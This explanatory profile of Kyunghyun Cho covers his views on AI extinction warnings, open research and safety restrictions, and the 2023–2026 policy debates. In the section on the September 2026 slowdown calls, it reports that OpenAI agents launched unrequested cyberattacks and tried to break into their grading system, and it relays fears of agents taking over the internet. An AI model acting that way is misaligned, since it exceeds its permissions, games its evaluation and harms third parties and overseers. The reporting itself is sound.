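# Kyunghyun Cho on open AI research and restrictions in the name of safety

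## Who Cho is and what restricting AI research means

Kyunghyun Cho is a machine-learning researcher and professor at New York University (NYU). He helped develop neural machine translation and attention, a technique that today's large language models rely on. He also publicly criticizes warnings that AI could cause human extinction. People who take those warnings seriously often propose restricting AI research by withholding papers and models, licensing developers, or slowing the whole field. Cho's view of such restrictions is a narrower question than his view of extinction risk, and it needs careful wording because "open" and "restricted" can each mean several things.

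Cho studied computer science at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and received his doctorate from Aalto University in Finland in 2014. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Montreal until the summer of 2015, working under Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for work on neural networks. Cho became known for two papers from that period. One of them, *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014), joined two neural networks. The encoder turns a phrase in one language into a list of numbers of fixed length, and the decoder turns that list into a phrase in another language. The team trained both at once to maximize the probability of the correct output given the input. Adding the resulting probabilities to an existing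 translation system improved it.

A long sentence, though, has to pass through the same short list of numbers as a brief one. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was a bottleneck and removed it. Their method, now known as attention, computes a new set of weights over the whole source sentence for each word of the translation, with the heaviest weights on the parts relevant to that word. It brought a single neural network roughly level with the best phrase-based system of the day on English-to-French translation. In 2017, researchers at Google built the transformer, the design behind most current language models, around attention.

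According to the biography on his website, Cho was a research scientist at Facebook AI Research from 2017 to 2020 and co-founded Prescient Design in 2021. The biotechnology company Genentech bought Prescient Design the same year, and he stayed at Genentech until January 2026. At NYU he holds the Glen de Vries chair in health statistics and co-directs the Global Frontier AI Lab with Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. The Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *一家连demo都没有的医疗大模型公司，凭什么拿到5亿美金？* (2026), names him as the head of Ortet, a health AI company founded in September 2026.

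### What "open" can mean

AI researchers have long shared their work freely. Shevlane describes how they do so in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with people in the field. Researchers publish papers at conferences and can demand only a citation from anyone who uses their ideas. Their peers also expect them to post the software behind the paper, so that others can check the result and build on it. They often post the trained model too, since the model is its own best description. Shevlane worries that this gives AI systems a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because other scientists judge them as knowledge even though anyone who downloads one has a working machine.

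Open AI research here includes open publication, open-weight models and academic access. Open publication means making research methods and results freely available, usually as papers and code. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set during training) are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Academic access means that university researchers can use, study and build on strong models, and can get the computing power to do so.

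People can want one of these without the others. OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and kept the weights private, so outsiders could read about the method but not download the model. A start-up founder who builds products on downloadable models needs the weights, but may not much care whether the developer explains how it trained them. A professor who fears misuse might oppose posting the weights of a powerful model and still want companies to let university researchers examine it on the companies' own machines.

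Academic access is the easiest of these to overlook, because academics can lack it even when everything is online. A university group may download a model but not own a computer large enough to run it. When a company does give academics access, Shevlane treats the scope and depth of that access as separate matters. They are separate because a researcher who can send a model questions may still be unable to look inside it.

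### Who restricts what

The restriction closest to ordinary scientific practice is a developer's own decision to withhold something. The standard historical case is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019 that could continue a few lines of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper about it but posted only a small version of the model, citing the danger that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. As part of what it called a staged release, the company put out larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

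The reasoning was that each smaller model would give people time to look for misuse before a stronger one followed. This works only as long as nobody else releases an equivalent, a condition Shevlane discusses at length. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2, a similar model trained specifically for fake news appeared, and a replication eventually followed. OpenAI's own paper must have helped the people copying the model, so publishing it worked against withholding the weights. With GPT-3, the price of the necessary computing power also became an obstacle, which Shevlane calls a "compute moat". Shevlane is lukewarm overall about attempts to build concern about risk into the way researchers share their work, finding some minor successes, slow progress, and resistance from the research community.

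Terms of use are a different kind of restriction, because they govern what people do with a model they can already access. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let developers and researchers use it through an online platform. A company that does this can set conditions and close the account of anyone who breaks them. A developer that posts a model's weights can attach the same conditions as a licence, but once the files are on someone else's computer, it can enforce them only through the courts.

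Licensing and export controls are government restrictions. Under a licensing rule, a company needs government permission to develop or release a model above some level of capability. An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or services to particular countries or people without permission. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. A scientist who dislikes one company's terms can look for another company's model, but switching doesn't help when a law covers every company.

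Finally, a slowdown or pause limits the building of models but not their sharing. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a six-month halt to the development of the largest AI models. The halt would not have required anyone to withdraw a paper or take down a model already released. Few university groups would have had to stop any work, since few could afford to train a model of that size. So whether someone supports or opposes a pause is poor evidence of what they think about open weights.

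### The Senate hearing and the extinction statement of May 2023

Two events in May 2023 prompted the interview in which Cho criticised the extinction warnings and the "hero scientist" narrative, the story that a few great individuals make scientific advances and deserve deference. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He said that the risks of advanced AI were serious enough to warrant government intervention, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Roose (2023) reports in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Altman also supported requiring developers of large, cutting-edge models to register for a government licence. The following week Altman and two colleagues proposed an international safety organisation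 modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. In a single sentence of 22 words, it said the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all ran companies building AI. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organisers had left out "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would have diluted the message. They wanted people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies to be able to sign.

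The hearing matters more to openness than the statement does. At the hearing, Altman backed a specific restriction, government licensing, as the head of a company that would have been among the first to need a licence. The statement contains no policy, so a researcher could sign it while posting model weights every week, and someone who favoured licences could still refuse to sign.

The list of signatories is also a reason not to guess Cho's views from those of his colleagues. Bengio, his former supervisor, signed the statement, but LeCun, with whom he now directs a laboratory, had not signed when it appeared.

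### The slowdown calls of September 2026

By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for slower AI development. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In an accident that summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that were unrequested and unrelated to their task, and had tried to break into the system that graded their performance.

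On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave that accident as one of two reasons for slowing down. A more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, might in six to twelve months be able to take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He proposed three steps:

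- Each company at the frontier, meaning those that build the most capable models, gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

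Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies take the time to make each model safe and outsiders confirm that they have done so. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from studying them, but that an extra year or two now would be well spent. He ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to get. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

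Support came within hours, but the supporters did not all promise the same thing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman then agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said that the details needed working through. Altman promised the most. He said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) also quotes him as saying that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Two companies had now committed to inspection, but the companies had not agreed on how fast to proceed.

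In November, Amodei turned the plan into legislative proposals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

The three steps of September deal with how fast companies build and who inspects them. They contain no rule about publishing papers or posting weights, although common safety standards could come to include one. The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and their job would be to check on the company. A university scientist with her own research question would have no more access to the model than before.

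Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected, writing that each company has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, since customers will not want agents that disobey them. He also pointed to the "significant liability" companies face for harm and to Meta's decision to delay an AI agent for several months (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that a company should stop to fix an unsafe product and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). Both arguments assume that whoever causes the harm will also pay for it. That is plausible for a faulty shopping assistant but much less so for the runaway agents Amodei described, whose victims might not be the company's customers.

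David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, also objected, arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to get rules that suit themselves. Amodei had partly conceded the point about adversaries, writing that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wanted to go much further than the companies, with a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

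In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and called the existing race among a handful of companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he objected to the idea that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Amodei, who was proposing the terms, ran the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

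## What Cho has said in interviews, posts and his blog

Cho set out his objections to the extinction warnings in an interview with VentureBeat in June 2023, shortly after the Senate hearing and the Statement on AI Risk. Nearly all his published answers concern the way people talk about risk, and none mentions publication, model weights or licences. The article's introduction mentions a moratorium on research, which it attributes to Bengio and to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. It then says, in the journalist's words, that Cho finds such "doomer" narratives distracting, but Cho's own answers give no view on a moratorium. VentureBeat edited the interview for length, so he may have discussed these topics in parts that were cut.

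### The interview of June 2023

Cho's main complaint was that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the whole transcript of the hearing and it made him sad. He accepted that a rogue AI could be dangerous, as nuclear weapons and climate change are, but it bothered him that nobody had proposed anything about the harm AI was already doing or about its immediate benefits. Senator Lindsey Graham had raised the military use of AI, and Cho said Altman could not offer a single proposal for regulating it. Nobody had discussed how AI might make health care more equitable.

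Cho did not oppose all regulation, since he complained that Altman had no plan for regulating military AI. He wanted restrictions on military use, but these are very different from restrictions that affect open research, because limiting what an army does with AI need not stop a professor from publishing a paper. Altman had backed government licensing at the same hearing, and Cho neither supported nor attacked that idea in the interview.

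That one hearing was his only evidence that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects. Even if he was right about Congress, the danger of extinction could still be real. His complaint matters to the debate over restriction mainly because legislators who spend months on licences for future models have less time for military AI. How much time a restriction takes from other subjects depends on the measure. For example, a law requiring outside tests before a model's release could cover bad medical advice as well as help with weapons.

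Cho also said the subject attracts so much attention because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, makes "a great story". He said people have always liked stories about things that resemble us but are different. He did not mind the public's fascination, but he objected to scientists and policymakers being either thrilled or terrified when their job was to be critical. He proposed education, starting in school, and showing people the small successes of AI as they happen. He was then spending half his time at Genentech, working on antibody and drug design.

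The interviewer pointed out that the Center for AI Safety, which published the Statement on AI Risk, got over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and some of its members treat AI as a leading threat. Cho said that he was not a fan of the movement, that it was driving the whole discussion of AGI and existential risk, and that too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex" about a doom that only they could see and prevent.

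This criticism of people's motives is a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but it doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. If funding alone could discredit a view, critics could dismiss Cho's optimism about medical AI because Genentech was paying him.

He also said that there were too many letters and that he had never signed any of these petitions, so his absence from a list of signatories is not evidence of his views. That includes the open letters of July 2026, which Willison (2026) summarises in *Open letters about AI development*. One, signed by 235 companies, defended open-weight models. Another, signed by employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. As a university professor, Cho would not have been on either list anyway.

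Techzine's sympathetic commentary, *Prominent researcher downplays AI fears*, says Cho puts "usual issues such as privacy and security" first in AI regulation, but he mentioned neither in his interview with VentureBeat. The commentary also argues that fear of AI feeds hype and so raises the market value of companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia. That may be right, but Cho did not make this argument in the interview.

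### Do subjective forecasts count against restriction?

Asked about Hinton and Bengio, Cho said he had immense respect for both. He said that any judgement about future risk requires choosing a probability distribution over what might happen and a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. He described both choices as subjective in a way that the hard sciences are not, and called that "perfectly fine".

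It is tempting to turn this into an argument against restriction: the forecasts are subjective, so governments shouldn't act on them. A simple rule shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a government should restrict some kind of AI research if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, r is the share of that probability the restriction removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the restriction. Let C be 1, so that everything is measured in units of that cost, and let L be 1,000 and r be 0.1. Someone who puts p at 10% gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10, which is ten times the cost, and should favour the restriction. Someone who puts p at 0.1% gets 0.1, a tenth of the cost, and should oppose it. The break-even point is a probability of 1%.

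If the question is subjective and nobody can say which of these people is right, then nobody can be sure that the restriction is a mistake, any more than they can be sure it is justified.

Whether uncertainty favours restriction depends on which quantities are uncertain and by how much. A person who gives each forecast an even chance of being right ends up with p = 5.05%, because the larger forecast dominates the average. The left side of the rule is then 5.05, well above the cost of 1, which favours restriction. But the cost is a guess too. If there is a 5% chance that the restriction costs 100 instead of 1, perhaps because it delays useful medicines for years, the expected cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, and the same person should oppose the restriction. These numbers are only illustrations.

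The quantity r is easier to study than p, because people can check whether earlier restrictions worked. Others copied GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. If withholding a model removes only a thousandth of the risk, then r is 0.001, and even a 10% chance of catastrophe gives just 0.1. So a person could share all of Hinton's fears and still think a particular restriction pointless. This is a better argument against withholding research than the one from subjectivity, though Cho did not make it in the interview.

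He applied the point about subjectivity to himself too, saying that he doesn't really tell people how he perceives AI risk because he is just one individual and his authority is "not well-calibrated". (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Yet in the same interview he said it was incorrect to claim either that AI is going to kill us all or that it is going to cure everything. Those claims are also forecasts about the distant future, and rejecting them requires making a forecast too.

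He was probably rejecting the certainty in both claims. He also said it would be ridiculous to write a letter saying there is "absolutely no way" a rogue AI could turn everyone into paperclips, a stock example of a machine pursuing a trivial goal at humanity's expense. That suggests he wouldn't put p at zero. He gave no number, and his remarks are consistent with a p above or below 1%.

### Does collective science answer the warnings?

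Cho's other argument was about the attention that Hinton and Bengio were getting. He said no scientist has ever stayed in a lab for 20 years and come out with AGI, and that machine learning has advanced through the work of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, around the world over decades. He used to think the hero scientist narrative was a fun story but had come to think it harmful. He said there was a reason the letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top.

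If an unknown graduate student had written the Statement on AI Risk and nobody else had signed it, its claim that AI might cause human extinction would be just as true or false. The collective history of machine learning is no reason to reject that claim, because it doesn't depend on who invented what. But who wrote and signed the statement does affect how far a busy senator should believe it without looking into the reasons, and Cho's argument bears on that.

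Some deference is still sensible, since senators cannot check everything themselves. Hinton and Bengio know a great deal about how neural networks learn, which is relevant to whether people can control them. That knowledge is less useful for predicting how governments and companies will behave. The expertise of famous researchers who think the danger is small, including Cho, has the same limit, and his remark about being one individual suggests he would agree.

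He was less careful when he endorsed a remark by Sara Hooker, then at the research lab Cohere for AI, and said that the people raising the alarm were loud but "still a fringe group" within machine learning. Here he deferred to the majority instead of to a few famous people, and he cited no survey of what the majority thought. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. They are hardly a random sample of the field, but "fringe" is the wrong word for them.

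Cho also did not say that research must stay open because it is collective. His premise could support that argument only with a further step, since nuclear physics was also the work of many people in many countries, and governments still had reasons to keep parts of it secret.

### The blog post of 2024 and the podcast of March 2026

In a December 2024 blog post, *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS’24*, Cho (2024) describes the mood among young academics at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Postdocs and PhD students near the end of their degrees, some of them his own students, were confused by a job market quite unlike the one they had expected when they applied about five years earlier. The worry he describes is about careers, not restrictions in the name of safety.

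In March 2026, Cho talked about who gets to use AI tools in an hour-long conversation with the podcaster Jon Krohn, Super Data Science's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026). He was teaching machine learning to 200 undergraduates and wanted them to use coding agents, programs that write and run software from instructions in ordinary language. About 80% of the students had never installed one. He did not discuss open weights, licensing or restricting research for safety.

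Cho thanked Google and Microsoft for giving students free access, and said he was "a bit sad" that another company did not. The transcript gives that company's name as "Swapik", apparently a mishearing of Anthropic. Some students' laptops were too old to run the tools well, so he sent them to Lightning AI, a company founded by a former student of his that offers some free computing each month. He wanted everyone to have access to coding agents, including the 99% of people who will never be star engineers.

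Here Cho clearly supports wide access, but to a finished product, and the obstacle he described was price. Someone could want free accounts for every student and hold any view on whether companies should post their models' weights.

Cho said more about academic access when he described his early work. In 2014 his group in Montreal was training its translation system on one GPU, the type of chip used to train neural networks, while a team at Google led by Ilya Sutskever used eight and got much better results. Cho said there are three ways to improve an AI system: more data, more computing power, or a better algorithm. He thought collecting more data was not a university's job, especially where there was money to be made from it. His group decided that university researchers should pursue only better algorithms.

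Cho described this as a sensible division of labour and expressed no resentment of Google. His account gives no reason to think he believes universities are owed as much computing power as the largest companies. But the gap then was only eight chips to one, and he didn't say whether the same division makes sense now that the gap is so much wider.

Cho did ask the government to loosen one restriction, on immigration. He was teaching the course because immigration problems had kept the professor who should have taught it from joining NYU the previous September. He hoped the administration was listening and would make immigration easier, because the country was losing talented people. He was objecting to a government barrier to research, though this one stops people for reasons unrelated to the danger of their work.

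Cho's remarks on the podcast only partly fit his attack on the hero scientist narrative. He called research an "extremely collective affair" and credited attention to Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern, who explained the idea to him one morning and had it working within three or four days. But he called Bengio, LeCun, Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another neural-network pioneer, "visionaries" who had seen today's developments coming 30 or 40 years ago. Bengio had rightly suggested that Cho work on machine translation when, as far as Cho could tell, nobody in the lab knew anything about it.

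If Bengio's foresight about research deserves that much admiration, why should his foresight about danger count for so little? One possible reason is that researchers can soon test a hunch about research, as they did with Bahdanau's idea within days, while nobody can test a forecast of extinction in time for the result to be useful. That would justify trusting Bengio less about extinction than about translation, but not ignoring him.

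When Krohn asked where AI was heading over the coming years and decades, Cho said he had "no clue". He guessed that changes that look dramatic in advance will feel much less so in hindsight, and that in ten years people won't feel they live in a completely new world. This is a reasonable observation about technologies people have lived through, but it provides little evidence about extinction, because no one would be left to look back.

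### Statements from the summer and autumn of 2026

On 3 July 2026 Cho spoke on a panel in Seoul about the state of AI research in South Korea. He said that defeatism had spread through the country's AI community, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] 조경현 뉴욕대 "韓 AI, 추격보다 큰 문제 도전할 용기부터"*, for ZDNet Korea. Whenever OpenAI, Anthropic or Google presented a large new model or a new line of research, he said, Koreans looked first for reasons not to compete. He agreed that the country had limited resources and had to choose its priorities. But he thought the bigger problem was researchers' fear that they could never reach the frontier, which narrowed what they tried to do and drove young people to Silicon Valley or New York.

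He also said that a government or a company cannot create a world-class research community by setting the technical tasks from outside. In his view, researchers understand the problems most deeply, so they should choose their own direction and have time for hard problems they may well fail to solve. His own career may have shaped this view. In the abstract for his NeurIPS 2025 keynote, which NYU published, he wrote that he had chosen some of his research problems intentionally and come upon others by "pure serendipity".

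Here Cho does take a position on how much authority outsiders should have over research, but he was talking about governments and companies that choose topics, and nothing in ZDNet Korea's report connects his remarks to safety restrictions. A ministry that funds only Korean-language chatbots is telling scientists what to work on, whereas a regulator that checks whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon leaves them free to choose, except in dangerous cases. Researchers may well be the best judges of which problem is interesting and still be poor judges of the risk to everyone else, particularly when their careers depend on publishing.

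In posts that same month, Cho criticised AI researchers who belittle other fields, continuing his earlier complaint about the authority people grant to AI's leading figures. This criticism is about how researchers behave and doesn't address what they may publish.

In a Korean-language video from September 2026, Cho discusses the fear of extinction and the motives of Big Tech. The video's description is not in his words, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks those motives are. People were debating the subject that month because the companies themselves had begun to call for a slowdown. If a company would profit from the rules it proposes, people should give its warnings less weight and look closely at who wrote the rules. They would still need to estimate the danger from other evidence.

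A company's motive can also be hard to determine. Financial News' *OpenAI at odds* (2026) reports that on 6 September Pachocki published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. On the same day, OpenAI released a report that emphasised accelerating research.

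## What Cho's own work shows about openness

Cho has said little about open publication, but he helped run a journal that practises it and has pledged money to the website the journal depends on. He also heads a company that plans to train its own models on private data. Actions can be better evidence of someone's views than an interview because they take time or money, though people usually act for more than one reason.

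### A journal with public reviews

In late 2021 Cho, Raia Hadsell of DeepMind and Hugo Larochelle of Google announced a new journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). It opened on 24 March 2022, according to their *TMLR is now accepting submissions* (2022). At the time, most machine-learning researchers published at a few large annual conferences. The founders said the field's rapid growth had brought crashing review websites, overcrowded poster halls and "disenchantment with the exclusivity of our top conferences". They mentioned complaints that conferences were slow and not very good at picking out the most important work.

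These complaints are about how researchers judge each other's papers. The founders were not defending open science against secrecy or regulation, and the journal opened eight months before ChatGPT, when few people were proposing to restrict AI research.

TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set out what happens to a paper:

1. The authors upload an anonymous manuscript to OpenReview, a non-profit website that handles peer review, and suggest an action editor to take charge of it.
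2. An action editor takes it on within a week. She can reject it immediately if, for example, it is off topic, looks poor or breaks the formatting rules. Otherwise she assigns at least three reviewers, and the paper becomes public, still without its authors' names. Members of the public can offer to review it too, and she decides whether to accept.
3. The reviewers post their reviews, and the authors respond. The reviewers then recommend a decision, in a window that opens after two weeks and closes after four, according to Robertson, in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, an audit of 4,865 submissions.
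4. The action editor accepts or rejects the paper.

An accepted TMLR paper links to its reviews, so readers can see the reviewers' objections and the authors' replies. If authors withdraw a paper before the decision, TMLR keeps it online, marked as withdrawn, and lets them choose whether to reveal their names.

The action editor has to answer the two questions in TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*. The more important is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims. The other is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and whether the paper explains them clearly. Suppose a team has tested a training method on one small model and claims that it improves language models in general. The team can satisfy the first question by running more experiments or by claiming less, and nobody has to decide whether the method is a breakthrough.

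Selective conferences have to judge how important a paper is. NeurIPS has one deadline a year and accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so reviewers reject sound papers because others seem more important. Their authors then usually wait months for the next conference and try again with different reviewers. TMLR accepts submissions all year and has no quota. Its public reviews are less unusual, since ICLR, another leading conference, also posts the reviews of papers it rejects.

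Cho, Kamath and colleagues report in the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (2024) that the journal had published more than 908 papers that year by mid-December, up from 550 the year before. It was receiving around 150 submissions a month, which suggests an acceptance rate of about half. This estimate is rough because the journal decides some papers the year after they arrive. The submissions were handled by 2,026 reviewers and 418 action editors. On 2 January 2025 TMLR announced Cho's departure as an editor-in-chief and thanked him for his "pivotal role".

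Cho never linked the journal to his complaint about hero scientists, but the two are consistent. The journal's reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, so they cannot defer to a famous author, and its rule of putting correctness ahead of significance leaves less room for eminent people's opinions about what matters.

A paper goes online when the editor assigns the reviewers, before any review is written. If a reviewer then noticed that the method would help someone build a weapon, rejecting the paper or persuading the authors to withdraw it would not take it off the internet. Only the editor's first look comes early enough to keep dangerous research from going online. Neither acceptance question is about danger, although reviewers can ask for a statement on a paper's broader impact. The order of these steps may matter little in practice, because many authors post their papers online before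 sending them to any journal.

TMLR's rules are good evidence that Cho wants ordinary research, and criticism of it, to be public early. They are only weak evidence that he would want a truly dangerous method published, because the founders of a machine-learning journal in 2022 had little reason to plan for such a case. The rules also encourage authors to supply code but do not require it.

### The OpenReview message

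On 18 December 2025 Cho signed *A Message from AI Research Leaders* (Pineau, Precup and colleagues, 2025), an appeal for donations to OpenReview. He is third of the seven named signatories, who together with one anonymous donor pledged $1,000,000. They do not say how much each person gave.

OpenReview had supported more than 1,300 conferences and workshops that year and handled over 278,000 paper submissions. The signatories called it chronically underfunded and wanted to protect "this infrastructure supporting open scientific exchange and debate in AI". Their statement is the clearest endorsement of open science with Cho's name on it, although six other people also signed it.

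The message doesn't conflict with his remark in June 2023 that he had never signed any of these petitions. He was talking about open letters on the dangers of AI, and he was describing what he had done so far, not promising never to sign one. An appeal whose signatories put up their own money also differs from a letter warning governments about AI. But the message shows that he will put his name to a public statement when he agrees with the cause, so the remark should not be read as a general rule against signing.

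The list also includes Bengio, who had signed the Statement on AI Risk, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who has publicly dismissed fears of extinction. Because two people who disagree so sharply about the danger both fund OpenReview, Cho's funding of it doesn't show what he thinks of the danger or of rules meant to reduce it. A researcher can want public peer review and still think that a few results should never be shared, even with reviewers.

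### The Global AI Frontier Lab

Cho and LeCun direct a laboratory at NYU that the university set up in partnership with South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, through the ministry's research-funding agency, according to Cho (2025) in *global ai frontier lab at new york university*. The laboratory reports directly to the office of the university's president, and its themes are fundamental research, trustworthy and responsible AI, and AI for health care. Its opening ceremony took place in Brooklyn on 24 September 2024, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Yan Lecun, Co-Director of Global AI Frontier Lab*, and Cho dates the official launch to early 2025.

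Professors and doctoral students from Korean universities come to New York for long visits. The space and the visitors were in place by the autumn of 2024, but Cho found it harder to get people on opposite sides of the Pacific to know each other well enough to work together. So the lab started a seminar every other week, held over dinner in Brooklyn and joined by video from Korea, where it was morning. Anyone who registered in advance could attend, and the organisers were considering broadcasting the talks on YouTube.

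In the post, Cho writes about people and doesn't mention how much computing power the lab offers or whether its researchers must publish their papers, code or models. Of these, computing power matters most for academic access. A visiting student from Seoul gets an office, colleagues and an audience, which help but can't replace computing power.

On 12 May 2025 Sung Ju Hwang of KAIST, Cho's old university, spoke on "Automating AI R&D: From Research Idea to Model Deployment" at a seminar open to anyone who registers. Sixteen months later Amodei gave AI's growing part in building its own successors as a reason to slow the whole industry down. The invitation does not show that Cho made a decision about dangerous knowledge, because nobody was proposing to restrict academic talks in 2025, Amodei's plan would not have covered this one, and the title doesn't show how much technical detail the audience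 heard.

In Seoul in July 2026, Cho said that governments cannot create a research community by setting technical tasks from outside. He was already running the lab with a government partner. That arrangement is compatible with his remarks as long as the lab's themes stay as broad as these three, since "fundamental research" lets researchers choose nearly everything.

### Ortet's private data and other people's open weights

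Cho's newest project is much less open. Ortet launched in late September 2026 with a $500 million commitment from Thoreau, which invests in health-care technology companies. Ortet plans to build a single model of the individual patient that covers biology, treatment, hospital operations and finance, whereas most medical AI tools do one narrow task. Cho argued in the announcement that patients' health "should improve with every interaction" but that the data and knowledge are too fragmented for that.

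Ortet has its first cluster of GPUs and plans to train its models from scratch instead of building on another company's online service, according to Pennic (2026), in *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab*. Pennic also lists "proprietary data networks" among the planned uses of the money. Ortet expected to have customers from the start, and its announcement contains no promise to publish research or post weights. A company that calls itself a frontier lab for health is not necessarily building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general systems, so a licensing rule aimed at those models might never apply to it.

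Patient privacy and competition are good reasons for a health company to keep a model closed, and neither has anything to do with extinction. At NYU, Cho and colleagues trained a family of small language models partly on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the patient records of the university's hospital system. Language models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, so posting the weights of such a model could expose patients. An investor who has committed half a billion dollars will also presumably want something that competitors cannot download for free. So if Ortet keeps its models closed, that won't show that Cho now supports restriction in the name of safety.

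Ortet has also used open-weight models, testing 34 of them on 50 health tasks in autumn 2026. With downloaded weights, a company can run a test on its own machines, repeat it later on exactly the same model, and avoid sending patient data to another company. These general advantages of open weights explain why someone might value other developers' releases without planning any of his own.

Ortet's chairman, Jeff Hammerbacher, also runs Open Athena. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists Open Athena's Marin models as open source, which he defines as releasing the training data and code along with the weights. Hammerbacher therefore leads one organisation at the most open end of the range and chairs another that is building up private data. He may think that different projects call for different degrees of openness, and Cho may too.

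### Cho's affiliations

Cho's jobs and board seats give him interests on both sides of the debate over openness. From 2017 to 2020 he worked at Facebook AI Research, which was known for publishing its work and posting its code. While he was there, it also posted the weights of some language models, such as RoBERTa in 2019. Its parent company became one of the main developers of open-weight models with the Llama series, but that series began in February 2023, well after Cho had left, so he shares no responsibility for it. He may well have picked up the laboratory's habits of openness, or gone there because he already had them.

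In June 2024 he was also on the board of Upstage, a Korean start-up, according to CDO Magazine's *Korea and NYU Set Up “Global AI Frontier Lab”* (2024). Upstage has posted the weights of some of its Solar language models, so a ban on releasing weights could have hurt a company he helped oversee. LeCun, his co-director at NYU, was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had a larger stake in open weights.

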